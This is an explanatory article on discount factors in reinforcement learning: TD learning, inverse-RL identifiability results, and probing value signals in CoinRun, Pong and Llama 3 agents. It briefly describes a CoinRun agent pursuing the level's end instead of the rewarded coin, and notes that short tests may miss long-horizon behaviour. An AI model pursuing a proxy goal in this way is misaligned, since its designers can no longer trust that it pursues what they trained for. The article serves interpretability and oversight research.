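# Reading value estimates and discount factors from the internals of reinforcement-learning agents and language models

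## Values, prediction errors and discount factors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from reward, a number it receives after each action. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called its environment. Rewards may come late. For example, a chess program might receive its only nonzero reward at the end of the game, long after the move that decided it. Agents therefore often estimate the reward still to come, usually counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. A number called the discount factor sets how much less.

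In most current agents, a neural network computes the value estimate, so the estimate should show up somewhere in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Researchers can record these activations, and if they find the estimate there, they may be able to infer the discount factor from it and so learn how far ahead the agent takes reward into account. They have tried parts of this on game-playing agents and language models. Neuroscientists have gone further in one respect by measuring discount factors in single dopamine neurons, brain cells whose firing tracks errors in reward prediction.

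### States, actions and values

At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or the picture on a game screen. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each available action. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish, though some tasks never end.

The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma, a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

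G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

This is the textbook form, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The next reward, r₁, has a delay of zero, so it is not discounted.

An agent can't know its return in advance, because both the environment and the policy involve chance, but it can learn the average return to expect. V(s) is the average return if the agent follows its policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the average return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one. A value estimate is the agent's internal prediction of either quantity. V and Q both depend on the policy, so the same chess position has a higher value for an agent that will play the rest of the game well.

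Every term of the return after the first contains at least one γ. Taking that γ outside the bracket leaves G = r₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step. The same relation holds between averages, and there it has a name, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over the actions the policy might pick and the states that might follow. When γ is below 1, only the correct values for that policy and that γ satisfy the equation in every state. The equation is useful for studying a network's internals because it relates γ to three quantities that an observer might be able to record: the current value, the reward, and the value one step later.

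### The prediction error

An agent could learn values by waiting until an episode ends and comparing its earlier estimates with the return it actually got. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single step the agent already has a better-informed estimate than before, made of the reward it has just received and the discounted value of the state it has reached. The TD error is the gap between the two:

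δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive error means the step went better than the agent predicted. The agent moves its old estimate a small part of the way towards the new one by adding αδ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose an agent in a corridor estimates the value of its current cell at 0.40 and that of the next cell at 0.60. It steps forward and receives a reward of 0.10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the TD error is 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.294. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the first cell rises from 0.40 to 0.4294. If γ were 0.5, the TD error would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0, and the estimate would stay at 0.40 because the two estimates and the reward are already consistent under that discount factor.

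The discount factor γ is part of the targets that the network learns to match, so it affects how the learned values of successive states relate to one another. The network need not store γ itself as a separate number.

Some agents simply take the action with the highest Q-value. Many others pair an actor, which holds the policy and picks the actions, with a critic, which estimates value during training. When the critic's TD error after an action is positive, training makes the actor more likely to repeat that action in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely. After training, the actor can run alone, so designers can discard the critic.

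### Discount factors and horizons

A reward of 1 at a delay of 50 steps is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 0.005. A seemingly small difference in discount factor can therefore determine whether a distant reward is worth pursuing or has almost no value to the agent.

The usual summary of a discount factor γ is its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 10 steps at 0.9. The formula is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the discounted return of an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. At 0.99, a reward delayed by 100 steps keeps 37 per cent of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more carefully, as the number of steps that holds all but a fraction ε of the total weight.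 For a constant discount factor, that number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At 0.99, 95 per cent of the weight falls within 299 steps and half falls within 69, which is also the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight.

| Discount factor | Worth of a reward of 1 at a delay of 50 steps | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10 | 6.6 |
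| 0.99 | 0.605 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 1,000 | 693 |

All of these measures leave out the size of the reward. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) notes that, for effective horizons in general, a large enough reward can outweigh its delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 delayed by 300 steps is worth 4.9, more than an immediate reward of 4.

Discount factors also apply per step, and a step can be any length of time. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) describes engine controllers whose interval between decisions varied by set-up. A fixed γ would have given each set-up a different horizon in physical time, so the researchers fixed the time window and calculated γ from it. In one case, decisions 10 time units apart and a window of 100 units gave γ = 0.9. OpenAI used values much closer to 1 for OpenAI Five, a system that played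 the team video game Dota 2. It raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run, and gave the half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes of play.

OpenAI Five also shows why the horizon matters for working out what a trained system pursues. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 14 minutes in games that last 40 minutes on average. A value that high favours destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as kills and farming (gathering resources). With the same rewards and a much lower discount factor, training would presumably have favoured farming. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's researchers took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training at longer horizons. Its win rate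 against the original agent rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, of 6 to 12 minutes.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour that designers do not want. An agent with γ = 0.9 values a reward 500 steps away at almost nothing, so it has no reason to give up reward now to get it. With γ = 0.999, the distant reward keeps 61 per cent of its value, and the sacrifice may be worthwhile. A tester who watches both agents for only 50 steps might see no difference between them.

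### Three discount factors for one agent

Designers know the γ they set in the training code, but they seldom choose it to express how patient the agent ought to be. They often settle on whatever value trains well. In a task that never ends, the sum of rewards can be infinite unless γ is below 1. Distant rewards are also noisy, since the same action can lead to many futures. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats discounting as a common way to reduce that noise, though it biases the objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusted the settings of an evolutionary algorithm, larger discount factors eased the long-horizon problem but made learning less stable.

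An agent is at a fork. The left arm leads to a reward of 1 after 50 steps, and the right arm leads to a smaller reward immediately. The designers set the agent's training discount factor, γ, to 0.99.

Suppose researchers then find a value signal in the agent's activations, and along the left arm the signal shrinks by 3 per cent with each step away from the reward, down to 0.22 at the fork. That pattern is consistent with an encoded discount factor (γ) of 0.97.

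Finally, suppose they vary the reward on the right and find that the agent turns right only when that reward exceeds 0.8. The behavioural discount factor, the one that best describes the agent's choices given an assumed reward, is then about 0.9955, since 0.9955 to the fiftieth power is about 0.8. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed reward, because other pairs of reward and discount factor could produce the same choices. "Effective discount factor" is a general name for either the encoded or the behavioural discount factor, as opposed to the one set in training.

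The figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect gaps of this kind. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) distinguish the discount factors in the objective, the critic's update and the actor's update. In theory all three should be equal. In the actor's update the factor appears as γᵗ, a weight that shrinks as the episode goes on, so at 0.99 an action 300 steps in would count about a twentieth as much as the first. Practitioners usually drop this weight, which amounts to using a discount factor of 1 for the actor, but keep a discounted critic. Many then judge the agent by its undiscounted total reward. Zhang and colleagues write that what the mixed update optimises "remains an open problem". If so, researchers can't simply read such an agent's behavioural discount factor off its settings.

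Zhang and colleagues' experiments also show why the practice persists. They trained PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robot tasks with critic discount factors (γ) of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and scored it on undiscounted reward. The best setting was always below 1, even though 1 matches the scoring. Noise explains part of this, but apparently not all. When the researchers gave the critic extra sampled next states to learn from, which ought to reduce noise, performance at γ = 1 fell markedly in four of six tasks, while at 0.99 the extra samples had roughly the expected effect. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a critic with no discounting generalises worse to states it has not trained on. On this evidence, a critic's γ partly reflects what is easy for a network to learn. The actor and critic shared no layers in these experiments, so a discount factor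 recovered from such a critic would describe the critic, and applying it to the actor would require a further argument.

The environment can also affect how quickly values fall with delay. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) develops an older result that discounting by γ is equivalent to a constant chance, at every step, that the agent does not survive to collect the reward. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a 1 per cent risk per step. (If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, its discounting may not follow a single γ and can become hyperbolic, with rewards losing value quickly at first and slowly later.) An agent that does not discount, in a game that ends at random with a 1 per cent chance per step, would therefore have values that fall off as though γ were 0.99, and an observer could mistake the risk of the game ending for the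 agent's own discounting.

### Reading and changing activations

The simplest of the standard tools for finding a quantity such as V in a network is the probe, a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict the quantity from the network's activations. They record activations in many states, compute the true quantity for each, fit the probe on some of the states and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it.

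Large language models add a difficulty because they spread a single concept over many units. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 8,192 numbers that each layer updates. Comparing each number with a TD error would require many statistical tests on units that mix several concepts, so they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that converts the list into a set of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the list from the few that are active. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features. Ideally, each feature then represents one concept, and researchers can compare single features with the quantity they are looking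 for.

A match between a feature and a value is only a correlation. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers intervene by changing an activation and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Demircan and colleagues set a feature to zero, or held it at a fixed value such as −10, then put the rebuilt list of activations back into the model and let it continue running. As a control, they also switched off features that had little to do with TD errors, because any damage might worsen performance. Another common intervention on language models is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text.

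Researchers using these tools have to ask both whether they can measure the discount factor an agent encodes and whether that discount factor governs what the agent does. An accurate measurement doesn't answer the second question. At the fork, a perfectly accurate probe would return 0.97, but the agent would still choose as if its discount factor were 0.9955.

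## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the discount factor

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait 10 steps for a larger one, and it waits. If the later reward is worth 2 to the agent, then 2γ¹⁰ must be greater than 1, which means its discount factor γ is above 0.933. If the later reward is worth 4, γ only needs to be above 0.871. An observer can therefore use the choice to bound γ only if they already know what the later reward is worth to the agent.

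Designers know what reward their code gave during training, but the trained agent may be pursuing something that merely accompanied that reward. An observer often wants to find out what the agent is pursuing.

Further choices of the same kind may still not reveal the discount factor. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 1 point now, 2 points after 10 steps and 4 points after 20 steps. It might value points at face value and have a γ of 0.933, or value them at their square (1, 4 and 16) and have a γ of 0.871. These two agents would make the same choices between single delayed amounts. Gambles would separate them, because only the agent that squares its points prefers an even chance of 4 points to a certain 2. That test works only if the agent maximises its expected return and cares about nothing except the points. Questionnaires that offer language models a sum of money now or a larger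 one later have the same problem.

### Many explanations for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy leaves undetermined. Their agent is entropy-regularised, which means it gets a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is a constant λ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is higher the more evenly the agent spreads them. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so an observer can infer from its probabilities how much better one action is than another. Without the bonus, the agent could take its best action every time, and the observer would learn only which action is best.

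For the optimal policy π of an entropy-regularised agent,

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where log is the natural logarithm and v is the agent's value function, bonus included. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the equation rearranges to

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the state that follows the action. An observer who watches for long enough can measure π, and can also measure how actions lead from state to state. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ and γ as well. That still leaves both r and v unknown, and they prove that v can be any function at all. The observer can pick an arbitrary number for each state and put these numbers into the formula, and the result is exactly one reward function for which π is the optimal policy and the arbitrary numbers are the correct values.

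A policy contains too few numbers to determine the reward function. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the n states.

The theorem holds for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so the observer can choose γ freely too. In the simplest case, v is zero everywhere and γ drops out of the formula, leaving r = λ log π(a|s). This one reward function explains the policy at every γ, including γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, comes close to this choice and so implicitly assumes that the agent is myopic.

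It is also possible to change γ and keep the agent's true values. Suppose the agent really has reward r and discount factor γ, but the observer believes the discount factor is γ′. The reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ′)E[v(s′)]

then leaves every Q-value as it was, because the extra immediate reward makes up exactly what the lower discount factor takes off the future. (This follows from the theorem if v is held fixed, and the same algebra works for agents with no entropy bonus.) In other words, a patient agent that cares about a distant goal can behave exactly like an impatient one that gets a reward for each bit of progress towards it.

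For example, suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 immediately or enter a corridor and collect a reward R one step later. With λ set to 1, it enters the corridor 80 per cent of the time. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so the corridor must be worth log 4, or 1.386, more than the immediate reward. If entering the corridor gives no reward, γR must be 2.386.

| Assumed γ | R that fits the observed 80 per cent | Predicted chance of waiting if the delay were 11 steps |
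|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.41 | 76 per cent |
| 0.9 | 2.65 | 46 per cent |
| 0.5 | 4.77 | 27 per cent |

All three rows fit the original observation perfectly, however long the observer watches, yet they make very different predictions for a longer corridor.

Watching the agent in the longer corridor would not be enough to determine γ. If the agent waits 46 per cent of the time there, γ should be 0.9, but only if the agent gets no reward on the way. An agent with a γ of 0.5 that also gets a reward for each move down the corridor, equal to 0.4 times the value of the cell it reaches, would behave the same way, waiting 80 per cent of the time in the short corridor and 46 per cent in the long one. Designers often add rewards for progress because they speed up learning, so such an agent is plausible.

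### What more observations can settle

Cao and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for an observer who sees the policies of two agents with the same reward function but different, known discount factors. Each policy gives a set of equations for the same r, so subtracting one set from the other eliminates r. This leaves nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the values that each agent assigns to each state. If the actions' consequences vary enough, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward function, each up to a constant. The constant in the reward function does not matter in a task that never ends, because adding the same amount to every reward favours no action over another.

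An observer can use two environments instead of two discount factors, as long as actions lead to sufficiently different states in each. In the corridor, the observer would need a change that affects the final reward differently from the rewards for progress, such as halving only the final reward. The agent's chance of waiting in the short corridor would then fall from 80 to 55 per cent if γ were 0.9 and there were no progress rewards, but only to 67 per cent if γ were 0.5 and there were progress rewards.

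As a deadline approaches, an agent with a fixed reward function changes its policy because it has fewer steps left to plan for. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can also use these changes to identify the reward up to a constant from a single agent, if the observer knows the reward at the deadline and the actions are again varied enough.

These theorems recover the reward from a known discount factor, but someone looking for the discount factor needs the reverse. The theorems also assume optimal behaviour in every environment. A network trained in one maze may act badly in another for reasons unrelated to its reward or discount factor, and an observer who treated those mistakes as preferences would infer both incorrectly. Measurement error is a concern even with optimal agents. Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies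 can become large errors in the reward.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the discount factors are known. They considered several experts who share one reward function but plan over different horizons, as intensive-care teams might if some take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. With a single expert, some reward function fits the behaviour at any γ. Each additional expert adds a full set of equations but only one new discount factor and one new value function, so the number of equations grows faster than the number of unknowns. If the discount factors are wrong, the shared reward function has to compensate for all of them at once, which is usually impossible with enough experts.

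Yao and colleagues checked this on three small simulated tasks with three experts each, trying combinations of discount factors at intervals of 0.01. In all three tasks, only the true combination had a reward function that reproduced every expert's policy. Two experts were not enough to identify the discount factors. In the simplest task, where experts weighed the size of a reward against the chance of getting it, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted perfectly. About 40 per cent of those reward functions gave large errors on new tasks.

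That is fairly strong evidence that discount factors become identifiable when enough agents differ only in patience, at least in tasks of this size and when the agents' policies are known exactly. The practical algorithms did less well. One, based on linear programming, ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not recover their true discount factors. In the simplest task, its estimates were about 0, 0.35 and 1.

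The method seems harder to apply to a single trained network, which has no counterparts with the same reward function. Researchers could train copies with different discount factors, but they would then have to assume that every copy had learned to pursue the same goal.

So far the agent has discounted by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider any rule that assigns a weight to each delay. They focus on hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), because behavioural research suggests that it describes people better than a constant factor does. Under any rule other than a constant factor per step, an agent's preferences can reverse as time passes.

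Their example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefits give 30 a step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. What the agent does depends on how it deals with this conflict. A "resolute" agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A "naive" agent buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

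One reward function and one discount function can therefore produce three different behaviours, and an observer who assumed a constant discount factor per step would misread them. With these rewards, an agent with constant discounting skips the gym if its γ is below about 0.59. The sophisticated agent would look like such an agent, even though the weight it gives the benefits at a delay of two steps is 1/3, only slightly less than the weight a γ of 0.59 would give them. The naive agent would be easier to spot, since no constant γ makes it worthwhile to pay for a membership and then go home.

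Skalse and Abate prove that a noisy version of the naive or sophisticated policy determines the reward function only up to one arbitrary number for each state, essentially the same freedom that Cao and colleagues found. They also show that an observer cannot use the inferred reward to predict how the agent would act if it discounted differently. This holds in almost any environment where episodes end within a fixed number of steps, whenever the two discount functions give different weights to a delay of one step. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the old discounting and different behaviour under the new. The result also covers ordinary discounting, so an observer who watches an agent with a γ of 0.9 cannot infer what it would do with a γ of 0.99.

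The theorems guarantee that these alternative reward functions exist, but the functions may be contrived, and an observer with good reason to expect a simple reward function could dismiss many of them. This seems right to me, but the observer would then be relying on outside assumptions about the reward as well as on behaviour.

### Why the training discount factor does not settle the matter

The value of γ in the training code can differ from the encoded and behavioural discount factors for several reasons, so an observer who can read the code may still need to infer the other two.

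The risk that an episode ends early can have the same effect as a lower discount factor. The invented agent at the fork had a training discount factor of 0.99, but its value signal shrank by 3 per cent per step. A 2 per cent chance per step of the episode ending would produce that gap, because it multiplies the discount factor by 0.98, and 0.98 × 0.99 is about 0.970. This shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 34.

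Researchers will then find 0.99 if they count an ended episode as a state worth nothing and include it in their averages, but 0.970 if they compare values only along the steps that the agent survived. They can't tell the two apart from behaviour while the risk stays the same. If someone removed the risk, an agent that tracked it separately could adjust at once, but an agent that had absorbed it into its learned values would keep acting as though γ were 0.970 until it had more training. And if only some parts of the environment are dangerous, values fall at different rates in different places, so no single number describes them.

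Designers may also lower γ to help the network learn. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that this amounts to regularisation, which means penalising a network during training so that it generalises better from limited data. For a basic form of TD learning, they prove that training with a lowered γ produces the same network at every update as training with the original γ plus a penalty on the square of each value estimate, if the rewards and learning rate are rescaled to match. For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as keeping it at 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1, cutting the learning rate by about 9 per cent and adding a penalty with a weight of 0.05.

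Since the two procedures give identical weights, no test of the finished network could reveal which one its designers used. Conversely, if designers leave γ at 0.99 and penalise squared value estimates with a weight of 0.01, the network learns the values that correspond to slightly smaller rewards and a γ of 0.99/1.02, or about 0.971. The activations would be consistent with 0.971 even though the training code contains 0.99, and 0.971 is close to the figure that a 2 per cent risk of termination produces. Penalties on a network's weights are more common than penalties on its value estimates, but for them the equivalence is exact only in special cases, such as a table with one entry per state and equal numbers of visits to each.

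Experiments by Amit and colleagues suggest that lowering γ can help when data are scarce. They trained agents on simulated robot tasks with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 did best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better when there were fewer steps. A designer may therefore have chosen a low training discount factor because data were limited, not because they wanted a short-sighted agent.

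Actor-critic agents also have the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues described, in which the usual actor update omits the weight γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective function, discounted or undiscounted.

The proof uses an agent that must make two correct choices in a row to receive a reward of 1. If it makes them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its undiscounted return is p₁p₂ and its discounted return is γp₁p₂. Maximising either return would give both choices the same weight. The usual update multiplies the learning signal for the first choice by γ, because the reward is still a step away, but leaves the signal for the second at full strength, because it omits the factor γᵗ that would have reduced it. For this update to be a gradient, some function would need a slope of γp₂ with respect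 to p₁ and a slope of p₁ with respect to p₂. No function has these slopes everywhere, because the first would have to change with p₂ at the same rate as the second changes with p₁, and the rates are γ and 1. The update still raises the return in this example, even though it is not a gradient. With a γ of 0.99 the imbalance here is only 1 per cent, but a choice made 200 steps before the reward would get about 13 per cent of the weight of the last choice.

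The update can even drive an agent towards the worst possible policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the agent has to use the same action probabilities in every state. One action leads to rewards of 1, −2 and 100 in turn, and the other to −1, 2 and −100. With γ at 0, the update gives more weight to the agent's preference in the second state (2 over −2) than to its preference in the first, so training drives the agent towards the action that loses 99 in total. Nota and Thomas chose a γ of 0 for simplicity, and say that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher when tasks are long.

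All eight of the widely used algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed omit the explicit weight, and only one of the original papers mentions it. Their October 2026 revision explains that the proof covers the plain update with exact values and fresh data, and does not by itself cover complete algorithms such as PPO, which change the update in other ways. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. On that view, the actor's behavioural discount factor might be closer to 1 than the critic's setting. Nota and Thomas's result also leaves open the possibility that no single discount factor describes the actor's choices.

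Finally, researchers may count steps differently from the designers. Suppose a game-playing agent has a γ of 0.99 per decision, and each decision lasts four frames. Its discount factor per frame is 0.99 to the power of 1/4, or 0.9975. Researchers who recorded values at every frame could mistake this for greater patience. In a language model, a γ of 0.99 per token becomes 0.82 over a sentence of 20 tokens. Researchers can easily convert between units if every step has the same length, but if some decisions take longer than others, a constant factor per decision does not correspond to any constant factor per second.

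### What an internal value signal would add

Behaviour does not determine v, the value of each state. If researchers could read v from a network's activations, they would have the n numbers that the policy does not provide. Cao and colleagues note that the policy and the value function together determine the reward completely, although they again assume that γ is known.

When γ is unknown, different combinations of γ and reward can still fit the same values and policy, but the range of combinations is much smaller. In the short corridor, suppose a probe finds a value of 2.609 at the entrance and 2.651 one step inside, and the agent enters 80 per cent of the time. If entering brings no immediate reward, then 0 = log 0.8 + 2.609 − 2.651γ, which gives a γ of 0.90. If entering brings an immediate reward of 1.06, the same readings give a γ of 0.50.

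The observer therefore still needs to know the reward on one step, but not how much the agent values the distant goal. Many games have long stretches in which the score does not change, so a reward of zero is a reasonable assumption there, and a regression over many such steps could average out errors in the readings. The method would still fail for an agent that had learned to value progress for its own sake, because its reward on those steps would not be zero.

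## Finding value estimates inside game-playing agents

A value estimate is easiest to find in a critic, which takes a game state and outputs the estimate. The output alone does not show what the estimate depends on. Designers also often discard the critic after training and keep only the actor. Researchers then have to search the actor's activations for a value signal that it may never have needed to learn.

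### Tracing a critic's output to objects on the screen

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, and the coin gives the only reward. In 2020, interpretability researchers trained an agent on CoinRun with PPO for about two billion steps, using a discount factor γ of 0.999. Their network takes in one small image at a time and has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the policy.

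If the coin counts as a reward of 1, the value output is the estimated chance of getting the coin, discounted for the delay. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, an output of 0.95 could mean a 95 per cent chance of getting the coin immediately or a certainty of getting it in 51 steps, since 0.999⁵¹ is about 0.95.

To see what raised or lowered the value, the researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. They applied it to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where activations respond to objects at particular places in the image. Their method, integrated gradients, scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual level in ten steps and measures at each step how sensitive the value is to each activation. An activation's share is the value's average sensitivity to it multiplied by its actual level. The shares add up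 to the difference between the actual value and the value with the layer at zero, apart from a small numerical error. Measuring sensitivity only at the actual level could mislead, because an activation that had already raised the value as far as it could would seem to have no effect.

The layer has 32 channels at every position, so the researchers grouped the shares into a few recurring patterns. Many of these patterns matched a kind of object, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value and hazards usually lowered it.

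The agent failed about one level in 200, and attribution helped to explain some of the failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw. Because the network has no memory, it could not account for the buzzsaw while it was hidden, and the agent drifted into it. The researchers also looked for moments when the value estimate differed sharply from what happened. At one point the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin detector. At another it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the crouching agent had activated the buzzsaw detector. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, but such errors can distort a calculation of γ. With no reward on that step, the jump from 95 to 98 per cent would suggest a γ of 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, when the true setting was 0.999.

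To test their interpretation, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one pattern, and then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
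| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The damage was specific to the targeted object. Enemies can turn round, which probably explains the rise in the fourth column. The damage was also incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32 per cent of levels. The edit therefore removed only about 40 per cent of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

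These edits are good evidence that the agent used the object detectors. They are weaker evidence that it used its value estimate, because the value and the policy share every layer except the last. Removing the buzzsaw detector would affect both outputs even if the policy did not use the value.

The researchers also trained an agent on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as a discounted value should, but attribution traced the rise to irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorised how many steps remained. It completed almost all of its training levels but only about 63 per cent of new ones. A researcher who recorded values only on the training levels might have fitted a discount factor to this rise without noticing that the estimate would be unreliable on other levels.

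### The coin or the end of the level

In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, usually near a long wall. An agent that valued the coin would therefore have received the same rewards as one that valued reaching the end. When other researchers later moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and carry on to the end. One commenter on this work had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end.

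Attribution had shown that coins raised the value, but it had not settled this. If the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same value in every training level but very different attributions.

The experiments with the moved coin also included attributions, and the same commenter identified several problems with them. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which lacked the squares that showed the agent's speed in the training images, so they were more unfamiliar than intended. The researchers also used the altered levels both to choose which patterns to examine and to measure their effects, so a coin pattern with a weakened effect might not have been chosen. Finally, a smaller effect of the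 coin on the value could mean either that the early layers responded to it less or that the later layers gave that response less weight.

An agent's value estimates fall with distance from whatever it expects to be rewarded for, so fitting a discount factor requires knowing what that is. If a network's values depended on distance to the far wall, but a researcher measured distance to a moved coin, they would fit the discount factor to the wrong delays.

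Changing the picture and observing the value output is a more direct test than attribution. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) make small changes to a state observed by a PPO critic and record how the predicted value changes. The critic was trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They conclude that, after enough training, it contains an implicit model of how its world works. In CoinRun, removing the coin or the wall while leaving the other could separate their effects on the predicted value. However, an altered picture may be unlike anything in training, so the critic's response could be an error rather than a sign of what it has learned to value.

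### Looking for value in an actor

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for representations of value in agents that play the two-player game Pong. They describe the work as an initial exploration. They trained the agents with PPO, at first against themselves and then also against earlier versions, and mostly studied one agent whose actor and critic were separate networks. Training did not require the actor to output a value, but the researchers thought it would probably need to represent value internally to choose its actions.

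They trained supervised probes on each layer, using the critic's output for each game state as the label. To find value estimates when no critic is available, they also adapted contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite outputs for paired inputs.

Pong provides such pairs because one player's gain is the other's loss. If a position is worth 0.6 to one player, it should be worth −0.6 to the other. The researchers let two agents play, recorded every moment from both players' viewpoints and ran both views through the same network. They then trained a probe with a loss that penalised it when its two outputs did not sum to zero. A probe that always output zero would incur no penalty, so they added a second term, with an adjustable weight, to reward informative outputs.

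The method had some success finding value in the last layers of the critic, though this depended on the form of the second term. In the actor, it instead found which side of the court the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Changing the weight of the second term did not help much, and only the supervised probe found something like value in the actor.

The loss explains this failure. "The ball is on my side" becomes "the ball is on the other side" when the players swap viewpoints, so it meets the consistency condition perfectly, and it satisfies the second term because it is always clearly true or false. A real value estimate might do worse, since it should be close to zero whenever the players are evenly placed. Dumas and colleagues tried normalising the activations to remove the two ball features, but did not test this thoroughly. More complicated games would presumably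 have many more features that reverse between players.

The supervised result in the actor is also hard to interpret. The critic predicted nearly even values until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could have matched much of its output by detecting that the ball had passed. An actor needs information about the ball's position whether or not it estimates value. The researchers judged the probes by watching recordings, and they note that they did not quantitatively compare the probes' outputs with either the true discounted return or the agent's own value. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the actor had a value estimate, though it does illustrate how a search for one can go wrong.

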